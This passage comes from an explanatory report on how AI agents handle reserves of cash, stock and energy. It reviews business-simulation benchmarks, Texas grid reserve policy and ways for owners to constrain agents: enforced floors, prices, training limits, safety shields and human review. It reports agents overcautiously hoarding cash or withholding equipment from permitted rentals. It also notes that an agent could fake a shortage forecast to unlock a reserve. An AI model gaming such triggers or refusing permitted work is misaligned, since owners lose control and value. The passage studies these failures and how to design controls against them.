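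Both experts built up cash in the first 20 months, while the economy was still good, so they had enough to absorb the downturn. They asked for money only four or five times in eleven years and closed the books in nearly all the other months. The difference between their results implies that one borrowed about $150 million and the other nothing, so debt wasn't essential. Nobody had told them when the downturn would come. They had the same tools as the agents, and the market analysis covers only the past. But people with many years in corporate finance know that a lender will probably face a recession within eleven years.

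An agent that checked only its cash balance would have had little warning of running out. Llama 3.3 70B never raised any money, yet its company's cash rose from $15 million to about $39 million before running out, on average in month 38.

EnterpriseArena's scoring overstates the value of a large reserve because it penalizes an agent for holding too little cash but hardly at all for holding too much. A surviving company's score is five times its latest annual revenue plus its remaining cash, minus a small charge for inquiries. The formula deducts nothing for shares sold to investors or for outstanding debt. Remaining cash made up about 90% of the experts' average score. A real finance director with $137 million in the bank and little revenue would have to explain to shareholders why the company had raised money from them.

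Qwen3.5-9B did much better than the far larger Qwen3.5-397B. The smaller model made about 16 funding requests per run, of which about four succeeded, so it may have survived by asking repeatedly, without foreseeing anything. The result could also be luck, because five runs are very few. A model with an even chance of surviving each run would survive at least four out of five 19% of the time, so one such result among the eleven models tested is not surprising.

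A later version of *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* covers 23 models and four agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools and memory. Only 15.4% of runs survived, so the poor result isn't specific to the framework used in the first version. Mistakes in what the agents observed also led to mistakes in when they acted and how much money they requested. Developers have since replaced GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and the Qwen3.5 models with newer models, so the results in the paper's first version describe the models of early 2026.

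### Underestimating what is still to come

An agent can't hold the right reserve if it misjudges how much it will need. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether agents can estimate how much more they will use to finish a task they have already started. They recorded each agent working without a budget limit, then replayed the run and prompted the same model for an estimate at each turn. The model could give a range or indicate that it could no longer finish within the budget.

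A range scores zero if the true amount falls outside it. Otherwise the score is

score = 1 − (width of the range / true remaining amount)

with a minimum of zero. If the agent really needs another 1,000 tokens, a range of 900 to 1,200 scores 0.7 and a range of 600 to 800 scores nothing. The score therefore rewards an estimate that is both correct and precise enough to plan with.

The tasks were solving a box-pushing puzzle, answering questions that require searching, repairing software and managing a warehouse. In the warehouse task, which is the closest to the problems described so far, the agent manages stock for 24 weeks under separate limits on money, time and storage space. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained the true amount about half the time in this task, the highest rate of the five models. The ranges from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B each contained it 17% of the time.

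In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining need more often than they overestimated it. This bias can leave a reserve too small even if the agent applies the right rule. In the earlier battery example, holding 89 MWh kept the chance of a shortfall at 10%. If an agent underestimates the average need of 70 MWh by a fifth, it holds only 75 MWh, and the chance of a shortfall rises to 36%.

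The models were also late to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still considered success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and their predictions changed sharply only in the last fifth of the budget. The delay is less serious than it seems, because Lin and colleagues picked out the failed runs afterwards, and some may have had a good chance of success at the 60% mark. Stopping the first time a model called a task impossible would have saved 28–64% of the tokens that failed runs used, and would have lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

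A more capable agent can be worse at estimating its needs. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 76% of the search questions, but only 23% of its estimated ranges were right. Sonnet 4.6 answered 71% and got 37% of its ranges right. Across all tasks, the correlation between success and the quality of the estimates was only about 0.35.

Training can help. A small model's ranges on the puzzle contained the true amount 10.5% of the time before training and 47% afterwards. A trained model reached 78.5% in a separate experiment on warehouse costs. But models trained on one task kept only 17–36% of their score when tested on another, so an operator would probably have to train an agent on the resource it will manage.

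Lin and colleagues asked for these estimates after the event, in runs with no limit. Their results therefore measure foresight, but an agent that estimates well might still spend too much.

### Seeing trouble and doing nothing

Two of Han and colleagues' case studies describe agents that failed to act. GPT-5.4 examined the lender's situation only once, at the start. It relied on the increasingly outdated figures from that check for 27 months, then stopped engaging with the task until the cash ran out. This was partly a failure of foresight, because the agent couldn't see problems develop without checking again.

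Qwen3.5-397B made almost four inquiries a month and ran repeated forecasts, but it never closed the books, and it didn't ask for money until it had almost none left. Han and colleagues describe this as analysis without action. The forecasts were also wrong. The projection tool uses assumptions that the agent supplies, so optimistic assumptions produce optimistic forecasts, and Qwen3.5-397B took those forecasts as confirmation of its plan.

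*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) separates an agent's forecasts from its actions more cleanly. In this test, an agent runs a software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. Every week it must forecast its cash four weeks ahead, and the researchers can compare the forecast with its actual cash. Costs often come weeks before the income they produce, so an agent that spends its cash on growth may go bankrupt before the new customers pay.

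In the early weeks, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 forecast their cash much more accurately than three weaker models did, but each went bankrupt in one of its three runs. GPT-5.6 Sol finished its best run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. The researchers' counts for each model add up to 25 bankruptcies in 48 runs.

This suggests that good forecasts are not enough, but it doesn't prove that the agents saw bankruptcy coming and ignored it. The published comparison uses only forecasts from the first four weeks, and an agent that predicts its cash well in February may predict it badly in June. Forecasts from the month before each bankruptcy would show whether the agents expected it.

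The software around the model also affects how often it acts. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took fewer turns per simulated day and earned less when they ran in the programming tools Claude Code and Codex than in the researchers' simple setup. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because those tools' instructions were written for software engineering. An agent that seems to neglect a reserve may be following instructions that encourage it to finish quickly.

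Money isn't the only thing the company has to keep in hand. It also needs spare server capacity, because when customers' use exceeds capacity, the overload is

overload = (use / capacity) − 1.

If capacity is 1,000 units and use is 1,100, the overload is 0.1. Any overload lowers the quality of the service and makes an outage more likely. Dissatisfied customers then cancel, and new ones arrive more slowly because the company's reputation is worse. An agent that buys too little capacity before a busy season can therefore keep losing business long after the season ends.

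A simple program with no language model ended with $15.8 million, more than any agent. It kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted server capacity to recent use. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Chen and colleagues tried many settings of this program and reported the best. Still, a steady policy could keep the company solvent and growing without the elaborate forecasting code that the best agents wrote.

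### Promising the same equipment twice

The third mistake is easiest to study in a business that takes bookings. In *OutfitterBench* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), agents ran a camping-equipment rental shop in Beijing for 200 days, from April to October. Some customers book tents, sleeping bags and chairs up to two weeks ahead, and others walk in and rent whatever is available. The agent sets prices, decides which bookings to accept and limits how much equipment walk-in customers can rent. Returned items need cleaning, so they are unavailable until the next day at the earliest.

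The shop starts with 3,000 yuan in cash, and the total cost of the equipment it owns may never exceed 2,142 yuan. An agent that reaches this ceiling has to sell equipment before it can buy more, and the sale frees room only the next morning. Weekends and public holidays bring more customers, and holiday customers tend to keep equipment longer. The agent can see the calendar and a weather forecast, so it knows when these peaks will come but not exactly how large they will be.

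Huang and colleagues ran each model once in each of two simulated worlds and compared the models with Calendar, a fixed set of rules. The table shows how much each added to the shop's value, which is its cash plus the resale value of its equipment, minus anything it owed. The last column is the share of waiting bookings for which the shop didn't expect to have enough equipment.

| Manager | First world (yuan) | Second world (yuan) | Average (yuan) | Bookings short of equipment |
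|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 2,460 | 2,653 | 2,557 | 6% |
| Calendar (fixed rules) | 1,104 | 1,135 | 1,120 | not reported |
| GPT 6 Luna | 1,237 | 658 | 947 | 9% |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 1,198 | 274 | 736 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 610 | 662 | 636 | 7% |
| Kimi K3 | 403 | −94 | 155 | 22% |
| GLM 5.2 | 120 | −582 | −231 | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −645 | −502 | −573 | 34% |

Calendar beat four of the seven models in both worlds. It accepts a booking only if the rent covers the cleaning and the equipment will be free, with a day allowed for turnaround. It also keeps 500 yuan in cash beyond what it owes customers, and stops buying equipment in the last 30 days. It doesn't change its prices for holidays or learn from experience. Its designers knew the simulation well when they chose Calendar's settings, which is an advantage over a model with no experience of it. But the models could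 read the shop's operating rules at any time, and any of them could have made the check that is Calendar's most important rule.

One run in each of two worlds is a small sample. Sol's lead over Calendar exceeds 1,300 yuan in both, so it is probably real. The middle of the ranking is much less certain, because MiMo added more than four times as much value in one world as in the other. Huang and colleagues tested no Claude Fable model, although Fable 5 ranked first among the models in CEO-Bench.

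The percentages in the last column come from the first of four diagnostics that Huang and colleagues calculated from the records. At the end of each day, they checked every waiting booking against the equipment the shop owned, expected back or had on order, so a booking that waited five days counts five times. The shop may still honour a booking that is short one day, because a delivery or a cancellation may cover the shortage. GLM's bookings were short in 31% of these checks, and it failed to honour about 27% of its bookings. A low percentage doesn't guarantee a good result, since Opus had few shortages but earned less than MiMo on average.

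The second diagnostic identifies the action that caused a gap by comparing the shop's expected supply just before and just after each decision. Sol, Luna and Opus left an earlier booking short in 2–5% of the cases where they confirmed a new one, compared with 14–20% for the other four models. A demand forecast wouldn't have prevented these conflicts, because the earlier booking was already in the shop's records.

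For example, DeepSeek had a customer due to collect three chairs on a day when only one would be ready, because the others were being returned that day and would need cleaning. DeepSeek had applied the cleaning rule correctly earlier in the season, but this time it concluded that same-day reuse must be allowed because the shop had already confirmed the booking. However, the system confirms bookings without checking supply, and DeepSeek itself had accepted this one. It wrote the wrong rule in its notes, which it relied on because each day begins with a fresh session. The chairs came back on time but were still being cleaned when the customer was due, so DeepSeek had to cancel the booking.

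Even the best model made this kind of mistake. Sol owned one long-running lantern and had promised it for days 90 to 92. Four days later, it looked up that booking and then accepted another for the same lantern on days 89 to 92. It didn't notice the conflict until day 88. The second customer took the lantern, and Sol paid the first customer 40.50 yuan in compensation.

Breaking a promise can still be the right choice. In another case, two bookings needed the same sleeping bag and pad, so DeepSeek paid 7.86 yuan to cancel the one worth 13.20 yuan and kept the one worth 73.50 yuan. Cancelling a day early was sensible because the compensation the shop owes rises as the date approaches, from 25% of the first day's rent with at least a week's notice to the full amount on the day itself. An agent that checks its commitments early can therefore pay less to cancel them.

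A company can overcommit its staff in the same way. In *YC-Bench*, He, Jain and colleagues (2026) had agents run a start-up for a simulated year, choosing contracts while the payroll grew. Suppose ten employees have 15 working days, or 150 person-days, and each contract needs 100. An agent that accepts one contract finishes it with 50 person-days to spare. If it accepts two and divides the staff evenly, each contract gets 75 person-days and both are late. He, Jain and colleagues call this over-parallelization. Only three of their twelve models consistently ended with more than the $200,000 they started with. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged $1.27 million, and GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million. Both models now have newer versions.

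### Holding equipment and cash for too long

GPT 6 Luna honored its bookings more reliably than most agents, partly by turning away rentals it could have accepted. On day 134 of one season, it stopped offering a ready-to-use sleeping pad to walk-in customers and held it for twelve days for a booking on day 146. A customer could have rented the pad on day 135 and returned it on day 139, a week before the booking. That rental would have earned the shop 9.76 yuan after cleaning and wear.

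Luna protected the right item on the wrong dates. With a single pad, the protection level should be zero until a new rental might not be returned in time for the booking, then one until the booked customer collects the pad. Even with a full week allowed for cleaning and delays, the rental on day 135 did not put the booking at risk.

Huang and colleagues found such cases with another diagnostic. On 40 days in each run, they replayed the day with the limit on one product raised by one unit. They counted the change as an improvement only if it earned more and left enough equipment for existing bookings, allowing three days for turnaround. Luna could have done better on 31% of those days, and Sol on 12.5%. Luna's average gain was about 1.7 yuan per day sampled. The researchers warn against adding these gains up over a season, because they didn't simulate how the agent would have responded afterwards.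 An agent that keeps almost nothing in reserve will also show few missed rentals, so this measure has to be read together with the share of bookings short of equipment.

The remaining diagnostic measures how much the shop earns from the money tied up in equipment. Sol earned 1.38 yuan a day for every 100 yuan of equipment it held, against about 0.97 for Luna and 0.96 for Opus. Opus kept its promises but charged too little. It charged less than Sol for 75 of the 77 bookings that both delivered on otherwise identical terms, and its total rent was 30–37% lower. For two four-day bookings of a table, chairs and cookware, Opus charged 33 yuan each, while Sol charged 60. Opus later turned down other offers because that cookware was already taken.

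Agents can also hoard cash. In CEO-Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly chose to spend less, wait and protect its money, and its best run ended with about $71,000 of the original $1 million. Cutting costs didn't save much because the company needed income from customers to replace what it spent. Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 never went bankrupt, but even their best runs lost more than 60% of the starting cash. All three would rank above Fable 5 if only bankruptcies were counted, although Fable 5 went bankrupt just once and finished its best run with $12.6 million.

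### Which tests announce the peak?

Like most of these tests, Vending-Bench 2 has no known peak in demand. An agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, the agent manages stock, prices and daily fees, and must handle disruptions such as late deliveries. It therefore needs some spare stock and cash. But Chen and colleagues describe the environment as largely stable, and found that models can build up profits fairly steadily. A high score is therefore stronger evidence of steady management than of saving for a peak.

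| Test | What the agent has to keep | What it can know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| OutfitterBench | Equipment, cash and room under the capital ceiling | Holidays, weather forecasts and the dates of accepted bookings |
| YC-Bench | Staff time and cash | Deadlines of accepted contracts |
| BAGEN | Tokens, or money, time and storage space | The budget limit, with no particular peak |
| CEO-Bench | Cash and server capacity | Only what it can infer about seasons, surges and the economy from records and social media |
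| EnterpriseArena | Cash | Only what it can infer about the downturn from past data |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Stock and cash | Regular fees, with deliveries that may be late |

The double bookings in OutfitterBench are the clearest evidence that agents use up reserves even when they recognise that they will need them. An agent that fails in EnterpriseArena may not have recognised the signs of a downturn. That explanation is weaker in OutfitterBench, because the holidays are on the calendar and the bookings are in the shop's own records.

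OutfitterBench provides less evidence about holidays. Huang and colleagues report results for the whole season and don't compare holidays with ordinary weeks, so an agent could have prepared well for every holiday and lost its money in between. Comparing scores across different tests can't show whether announcing a peak helps, because the tests use different models, businesses and scoring rules. Finding out would take two runs of the same simulated season, one with the holidays marked on the agent's calendar and one without.

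## How can a reserve be protected from the agent that manages it?

The camping shop's agents promised the same equipment twice even though they could look up every booking. An owner who can't rely on an agent's judgement can limit what it can spend. The owner can set a minimum level that the agent can't take the reserve below, charge it for using the reserve, build a limit into its training or control software, or give part of the decision to a fixed rule or a person.

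### A floor and its release rule

A floor is a minimum reserve that the agent can't draw below. The software that carries out the agent's orders must enforce it, so that the battery's controller blocks the sale or the bank refuses the payment. An instruction in a language model's prompt isn't enough, because models can lose track of instructions over a long task. An enforced floor protects the reserve whatever makes the agent overspend, whether a short-sighted reward, a bad forecast or a forgotten plan.

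A floor also needs a release rule, or the reserve would be worthless. Suppose a 100 MWh battery has to supply 20 MWh an hour from six to nine in the evening. Its rule might be:

- Until six, the agent can't take the charge below 60 MWh. The floor then falls steadily by 20 MWh an hour and reaches zero at nine.
- Before six, the controller releases 10 MWh at a time if the grid operator forecasts a shortage within ten minutes. A named person on duty can also release energy, but the agent can't.
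- Energy released early may go only to customers who would otherwise lose power.
- The release ends when the shortage does, and the battery then recharges to the floor as soon as there is power to spare.

The condition for opening the reserve should depend on something the agent doesn't control. If the reserve opens when the agent forecasts a shortage, the agent can gain access by forecasting one. If it opens when the unprotected part runs out, the agent can gain access by using that part up early.

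The main objection to a floor is that it can hold a reserve back when people need it, and Texas has the best-documented case.

### What withholding a reserve cost Texas

ERCOT introduced its Contingency Reserve Service in June 2023. Offline gas turbines and batteries that could respond within ten minutes provided most of it. The software that dispatches power stations could not use this capacity until ERCOT's operators released it. They generally did not release it even when the software had no other plants left to dispatch and prices reached $5,000 per MWh.

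Potomac Economics, the independent monitor of the Texas market, estimated in its *2023 State of the Market Report* (2024) that withholding the reserve raised real-time market costs by roughly $12 billion between 10 June and the end of November. It based the estimate on a rerun of ERCOT's market software with 75% of the withheld reserve released. A separate measure of scarcity, based on the total reserves available, mostly showed no shortage at the time.

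ERCOT (2024) called figures of $8 billion to $12 billion for what consumers paid "absolutely false". It pointed out that buyers arrange most of their power in advance, at prices that don't follow the real-time market. It put the cost of buying the reserve in 2023 at $669 million, and blamed much of the year's price increase on a very hot summer and higher peak demand.

ERCOT's $669 million is what it paid plants to stand by, while the monitor's $12 billion is the effect of higher prices on the real-time market. The monitor wrote that customers probably bore only a fraction of that, because less than 20% of consumption was exposed to real-time prices. Much of the $12 billion was also a transfer from buyers to power station owners rather than wasted fuel. So ERCOT was right that Texans didn't pay an extra $12 billion that year. But its figure excludes the effect on energy prices, and high real-time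 prices also make the next round of contracts more expensive. If the monitor's simulation is even roughly right, consumers lost more than $669 million.

The consultancy Aurora blamed the price spikes on weather and power station breakdowns. It studied ten expensive days in the summer of 2023 and calculated that energy would have cost $8.3 billion less if demand had stayed at ERCOT's forecast peak. This estimate and the monitor's can both be right. When supply falls just short of demand, either lower demand or more supply prevents the price spike, so the two estimated savings can overlap.

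The monitor also estimated that the reserve was worth $12 million from 10 June to 31 August, by multiplying the reduction in the chance of power cuts by a cost of $20,000 per MWh. ERCOT paid $608 million for the reserve over that period. The estimate leaves out the emergency of 6 September, when the reserve was much more useful. But ERCOT released at most 2,600 MW that day, for just under six hours. Even if every megawatt-hour had prevented a power cut, the release would have been worth about $310 million at $20,000 per MWh, roughly half of the $608 million.

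### When to release the reserve

ERCOT counted 52 releases of its contingency reserve between June 2023 and May 2024. Of these, 16 helped frequency recover after a large plant failed, and 19 covered a rapid rise in net demand. The dispute was over how bad conditions should get before ERCOT released the reserve.

ERCOT's *ECRS Manual Deployment Triggers* (2024) proposed releasing the reserve once the dispatch software had been at least 40 MW short for ten consecutive minutes. Owners would have had to offer the released energy at $750 per MWh or more. ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2024) adds that operators would release the reserve in small blocks, keep some back to steady the frequency, and recall it once the shortage had ended and frequency was above 59.97 Hz.

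The monitor, Potomac Economics (2024), recommended an earlier trigger in its comments to the state's regulator. ERCOT would release a block, for example 500 MW, as soon as the software forecast a shortage ten minutes ahead. The monitor estimated that ERCOT's rule would have reduced the 2023 market cost from $12.5 billion to $5.7 billion. Lowering the minimum price to $100 would still have left a cost of more than $3.6 billion, so waiting for a shortage was expensive even without the high minimum price. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Technical Advisory Committee Briefs* (2024) reported that the regulator rejected the proposal on 25 July 2024 and that ERCOT changed its control-room procedures instead.

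The monitor argued that a release usually leaves total reserves unchanged, because when an offline turbine starts, plants that are already running can reduce their output and raise it again within minutes. This is true of capacity, but a battery that discharges has less energy for the rest of the evening, whatever the other plants do. Its release rule therefore also has to account for how much of the peak is still to come.

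ERCOT and its market monitor, Potomac Economics, still disagree about how large the reserve should be. In *Comments on ERCOT's 2026 AS Methodology* (2025), Potomac Economics calculated that about 3.6 GW of contingency and non-spinning reserve would meet a one-in-ten reliability standard, while ERCOT proposed to buy 8.3 GW. ERCOT also proposed to vary the amount by hour, with more reserve at riskier times (Mago, 2025, *Recommendation regarding 2026 ERCOT Methodologies for Determining Minimum Ancillary Service Requirement*). A year later, the monitor's director, McDonald, still considered the reserves excessive, and argued in *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT* (2026) that they push energy prices down and so weaken the incentive to build power stations.

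The monitor measures scarcity by the reserve available at a given moment. Collins (2026), writing for ERCOT in *Preliminary Response to IMM 2025 State of the Markets Report*, objected that this is no longer accurate. The objection has some force, since a battery that can deliver 100 MW now may be empty in an hour. But McDonald found a surplus in 2025 even after removing the effect of ERCOT's emergency measures.

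### A price on the reserve

An owner can also let the agent use the reserve but charge it for doing so. Texas did this from 2013 with an operating reserve demand curve, which puts a higher price on reserves as they run down. Roughly,

price of reserve = probability of losing load at the present reserve level × cost of lost load.

Losing load means cutting off customers. If a power cut costs $5,000 per MWh and the probability is 2%, the price is $100, so the agent should keep a unit unless using it now earns more than that. With invented probabilities, a curve might look like this:

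| Reserve left | Chance of losing load | Price per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 MW | 0.1% | $5 |
| 6,000 MW | 0.5% | $25 |
| 5,000 MW | 2% | $100 |
| 4,000 MW | 10% | $500 |

An agent that can earn $120 per MWh should use some of the reserve when 5,000 MW is left, but none when only 4,000 MW is left. A fixed floor at 5,000 MW would stop the agent from using the reserve in both cases.

The price also adjusts when conditions change. In Texas, according to McDonald, the curve added an average of $6.94 per MWh to energy prices in 2022 but only $0.02 in 2025, because new solar plants and batteries had made reserves plentiful. But the curve didn't prevent the problems of 2023, because ERCOT was withholding its contingency reserve regardless of the curve.

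Under the market design that Texas adopted in December 2025, each reserve service has its own demand curve. Collins's *Commercial Markets Update* (2026) reported that the software put energy first when the grid needed it more urgently, and that reserve prices rose as supply tightened. In February 2026, for the first time in more than two years, ERCOT did not have to order any power station to start outside the market. The weather was mild that month, so this was not a hard test. The new design is also harder to audit. The software doesn't separately calculate how much scarcity adds to the energy price, so Potomac Economics' *ERCOT IMM Monthly Reports to PUCT* (2026) can no longer show it.

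A price is only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate it. At a 2% risk, a unit of reserve is worth $100 if a lost MWh costs $5,000, but $400 at the monitor's figure of $20,000 and about $714 at the $35,685 that Texas uses for planning. An agent offered $300 for a unit would sell in the first case and wait in the other two.

Timing matters even more before a known peak, because the curve uses the present reserve level. If reserves are plentiful at two in the afternoon, the price is close to zero and the agent sells energy that people will need at seven. The monitor, Potomac Economics, criticised Texas's dispatch for a similar reason. Dispatch looks only five minutes ahead, so it doesn't account for whether a battery's charge would be worth more later. Potomac Economics has recommended software that plans over several intervals, which ERCOT considered in 2016 and judged too expensive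 for its benefits.

The owner should therefore charge the agent for the risk that using a unit early will leave a shortage at the peak. If a unit used at two o'clock has a 10% chance of being missing at seven, and a missing unit costs $5,000, the agent should pay $500 to use it. This price is the value of holding the unit, and calculating it requires a forecast that extends to the end of the peak.

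A price doesn't stop an agent that overestimates its earnings. If it expects to make $600 from a sale that brings in $60, it will pay the $500 and use up the reserve. Where running out would be disastrous, the owner should set a floor as well as a price.

### Limits in training

Constrained reinforcement learning gives the agent a limit that is separate from its reward. If the action in step t earns a reward r_t and uses up c_t of an allowance d, the agent learns to

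maximise the expected sum of r_t, while the expected sum of c_t stays at or below d.

A common method subtracts a penalty of λ × c_t from the reward. Training sets λ by raising it for as long as the agent uses too much.

A limit on expected use may not protect the reserve every day, because it only constrains the average. Suppose the owner of a full 100 MWh battery wants 89 MWh left for the evening, and so allows the agent to sell 11 MWh before then. An agent that sells 22 MWh on half the days and nothing on the others meets this limit on average, but it starts half the evenings with only 78 MWh.

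To prevent this, the designer can include the remaining allowance, z, in the state, which is the information the agent sees at each step:

z_0 = d, and z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t.

Any step that takes z below zero then incurs a large penalty. An agent that has already sold 8 MWh sees that it has 3 MWh left and can learn to save them for a better price. The limit now applies to every day, not only to the average.

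For a battery that starts the day full and can't recharge, the state of charge gives the agent the same information as the extra variable. The variable is more useful when the agent can't otherwise tell how much it has used. For example, the air-conditioning controller described earlier could switch off only three times a day, and it couldn't tell from the temperature how many switch-offs it had left.

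An agent trained this way still learns the limit by breaking it in a simulator, and a penalty can't guarantee how it will behave in conditions it never encountered there. The owner also has to calculate the size of the allowance separately, using the newsvendor rule or another calculation of the cost of running out.

### A safety shield

The owner can also check every action just before the agent carries it out. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested such a check, called a safety shield, in the grid simulator Grid2Op. The agent proposes an action, such as disconnecting a line, and the shield simulates the grid one step ahead. If any line would carry more than 98% of its limit, the shield blocks the action and the agent does nothing instead.

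Malik compared several controllers on a small grid after a forced line failure, in 20 runs of up to 200 steps. In the hierarchical controller, the agent chooses from a short list of network changes, and a shield does the safety check.

| Controller | Average steps survived | Highest line loading | Blocked actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Trained agent with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
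| Hierarchical agent with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

With the shield, the ordinary agent lasted three times as long. Lines still reached 114% of their limit on average, although Malik says the shield enforces safety whatever the agent does. After a line fails, the others may overload even if the agent does nothing, so blocking its actions can't always keep the grid safe. On a larger grid, every controller lasted all 200 steps, including the agent without a shield, so that test provides little evidence about whether the shield was necessary.

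A shield like this could not protect a reserve for a peak hours away. Grid2Op usually works in five-minute steps, so a one-step check covers only the next five minutes. Suppose an agent sells 5 MWh in each step from a 100 MWh battery in the early afternoon, and no sale overloads a line. The shield allows every sale, and the battery is empty in an hour and 40 minutes. When the peak arrives, no safe action is left. Malik's shield also checks only line loadings, not stored energy. He names longer predictions as future work.

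The owner can fix this by calculating in advance how much charge the battery needs at each time, which avoids simulating the whole day at every step. For the earlier battery that recharges at 25 MWh an hour, those amounts were 39 MWh with two hours of charging left and 64 MWh with one. A shield then only has to compare the next step's charge with the required amount, which already allows for the peak. If the charge falls below that amount, doing nothing is no longer safe and the shield has to make the battery charge.

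The block that Stappert and colleagues put on their air-conditioning agent worked in a similar way. It used the day's forecast to save switch-offs hours ahead of a peak. If the forecast is bad, such a block can save the reserve for the wrong hours.

### Dividing the work

Some decisions about a reserve are calculations, and others depend on noticing that something has changed. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a fixed rule and a language model do better together than apart. Its benchmark, InventoryBench, has 1,320 cases in which a shop must repeatedly order one product, 720 with artificial demand and 600 with sales data from the clothing company H&M.

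The rule, which comes from operations research, estimates future demand from past sales, works out a target stock from the costs of having too much and too little, and orders enough to reach it. The score is the shop's profit as a share of what it would earn by meeting all demand with nothing left over. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Flash. The last two columns separate the 880 cases with reliable deliveries from the 440 where each order had a one-in-four chance of never arriving.

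| Who orders | All cases | Reliable deliveries | Orders late or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.445 | 0.590 | 0.154 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.565 | 0.353 |
| Model, advised by the rule | 0.538 | 0.614 | 0.385 |
| Rule, using the model's forecast | 0.501 | 0.631 | 0.218 |

The model advised by the rule did best overall, 21% better than the rule alone. When deliveries were reliable, though, the rule outperformed the model, and the best arrangement was for the model to forecast demand and the rule to place the order. The model was good at detecting lasting rises or falls in demand and could draw on general knowledge, such as that swimwear sells in summer. But it mistook random variation for patterns and had trouble tracking orders that had not yet arrived.

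The model's overall lead over the rule came from the cases with lost orders. The rule could not recognise a lost order, so it could keep counting goods that would never arrive as incoming stock. A programmer could fix much of this by making the rule write off overdue orders, so the model's lead would be smaller against a more complete rule.

Baek and colleagues also varied the costs so that the newsvendor rule's target was to have enough stock 50%, 80% or 95% of the time. As the target rose from 50% to 95%, the share of periods in which the model had stock left over rose only from 73.6% to 76.4%, while the rule's share rose from 47.0% to 59.7%. Neither could match the targets exactly because deliveries take time, but the model hardly responded to the cost of running out. An owner who tells such a model that a shortage has become ten times as expensive can't count on it to hold much more,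 so it is safer to let a formula set the amount.

Baek and colleagues also ran a classroom experiment with 69 people. Each person was to manage three products, each under a different arrangement, and together they completed 187 games.

| Who made each order | With what help | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | None | 0.376 |
| Model | The rule's advice | 0.482 |
| Model | The rule's advice, and guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
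| Person | The rule's advice | 0.466 |
| Person | Advice from the rule and the model | 0.534 |

People who saw both recommendations and made every decision themselves did best. They could, for example, step in when the model failed to notice a lost order. People who only gave the model occasional guidance did not improve its score. This was a voluntary game with three products and no money at stake, and Gemini 3 Flash is no longer a leading model, so the gap may be different now.

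A person can check a weekly order, but not the 288 decisions a day made by a battery agent that acts every five minutes. For the battery, a person should review only the few decisions that matter most, such as whether to release the reserve early. The agent can trade above the reserve floor without approval.

### Which design suits which resource?

The choice depends mainly on how quickly the resource refills and how soon a mistake becomes visible.

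| Resource | Suitable protection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir or emergency fuel | A floor, with an outside body deciding on release | It may take months to refill |
| Battery that trades every day | A price based on the coming peak, above a small floor | It can usually refill by the next day, and its value changes by the hour |
| Power lines | A shield that looks a few minutes ahead | An overload shows up almost at once |
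| Spare servers | A check that enough machines can return in time | Nobody can store unused server time |
| Project budget | A separate account for the peak, and a visible allowance for the rest | Nothing else may stop early spending |
| Shop stock or rental equipment | A rule for quantities and availability, with a model or person handling exceptions | The calculation is routine, but demand and deliveries can change |

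For the servers, the check has to cover at least the time it takes to recall a machine. If recall takes ten minutes, a check that covers only the next five will allow jobs that leave urgent users waiting.

The camping shop most needs a rule. Software that refused any booking when the equipment wasn't available would have stopped GPT 6.1 Sol from promising the shop's only lantern twice, and Sol could still have set the prices. The rule could also let the agent cancel a small booking early to make room for a much more valuable one.

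## How should an agent's handling of margins be tested?

An agent that wastes its reserve can score the same as one that manages it well if the peak turns out to be mild. In the earlier three-period example, a manager has 10 units to divide between ordinary uses and a peak that needs either 4 or 8. Suppose three agents differ only in how much they spend in the first period, and all make the best choices after that.

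| Spent in period 1 | Score if the peak is small | Score if the peak is large | Average if both are equally likely | Average if 10% of peaks are large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | −6 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.8 |

If a test has only one run, the reckless agent, which spends 4 units, ties for first when the peak is small, and the agent that spends nothing ties for first when the peak is large. The test needs a run with each size of peak to pick out the agent that spends 2 units.

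If large peaks are rare, a test that draws its peaks at random may not include any. When each run has a 10% chance of a large peak, there is a 59% chance that five runs will include none, and it takes 29 runs to bring that below 5%. The probability of a large peak also affects how the agents rank. At 10%, the reckless agent is better than the one that spends nothing, so a tester who reports an average has to state the probability used.

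It helps to check the reserve as well as the score. After the first period, the reckless agent has 6 units left for a peak that may need 8, and the tester can see this even if the peak turns out to be small.

### Changing one thing at a time

A good test uses several versions of one simulated season, keeping the weather, prices and customers the same except for what the tester wants to study. The two most important things to vary are whether the peak happens and whether the agent is told about it, which together give four versions.

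| | The peak comes | No peak comes |
|---|---|---|
| **Announced** | The agent should save for it | The agent should save just as much, then release it |
| **Not announced** | The agent should hold what past peaks justify | The same |

Until the peak is due, the agent has the same information in both versions of a row, so it should behave the same way on average. If it holds no more in reserve after an announcement than without one, it is ignoring the announcement. The false alarm shows how quickly the agent starts using its reserve again once the danger has passed.

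The tester can then vary the forecast, the prices, the instructions and the chance to refill. For the 100 MWh battery from the earlier sections, the newsvendor rule gives the right amount to hold in most of these cases.

| Version of the test | Right amount to hold |
|---|---|
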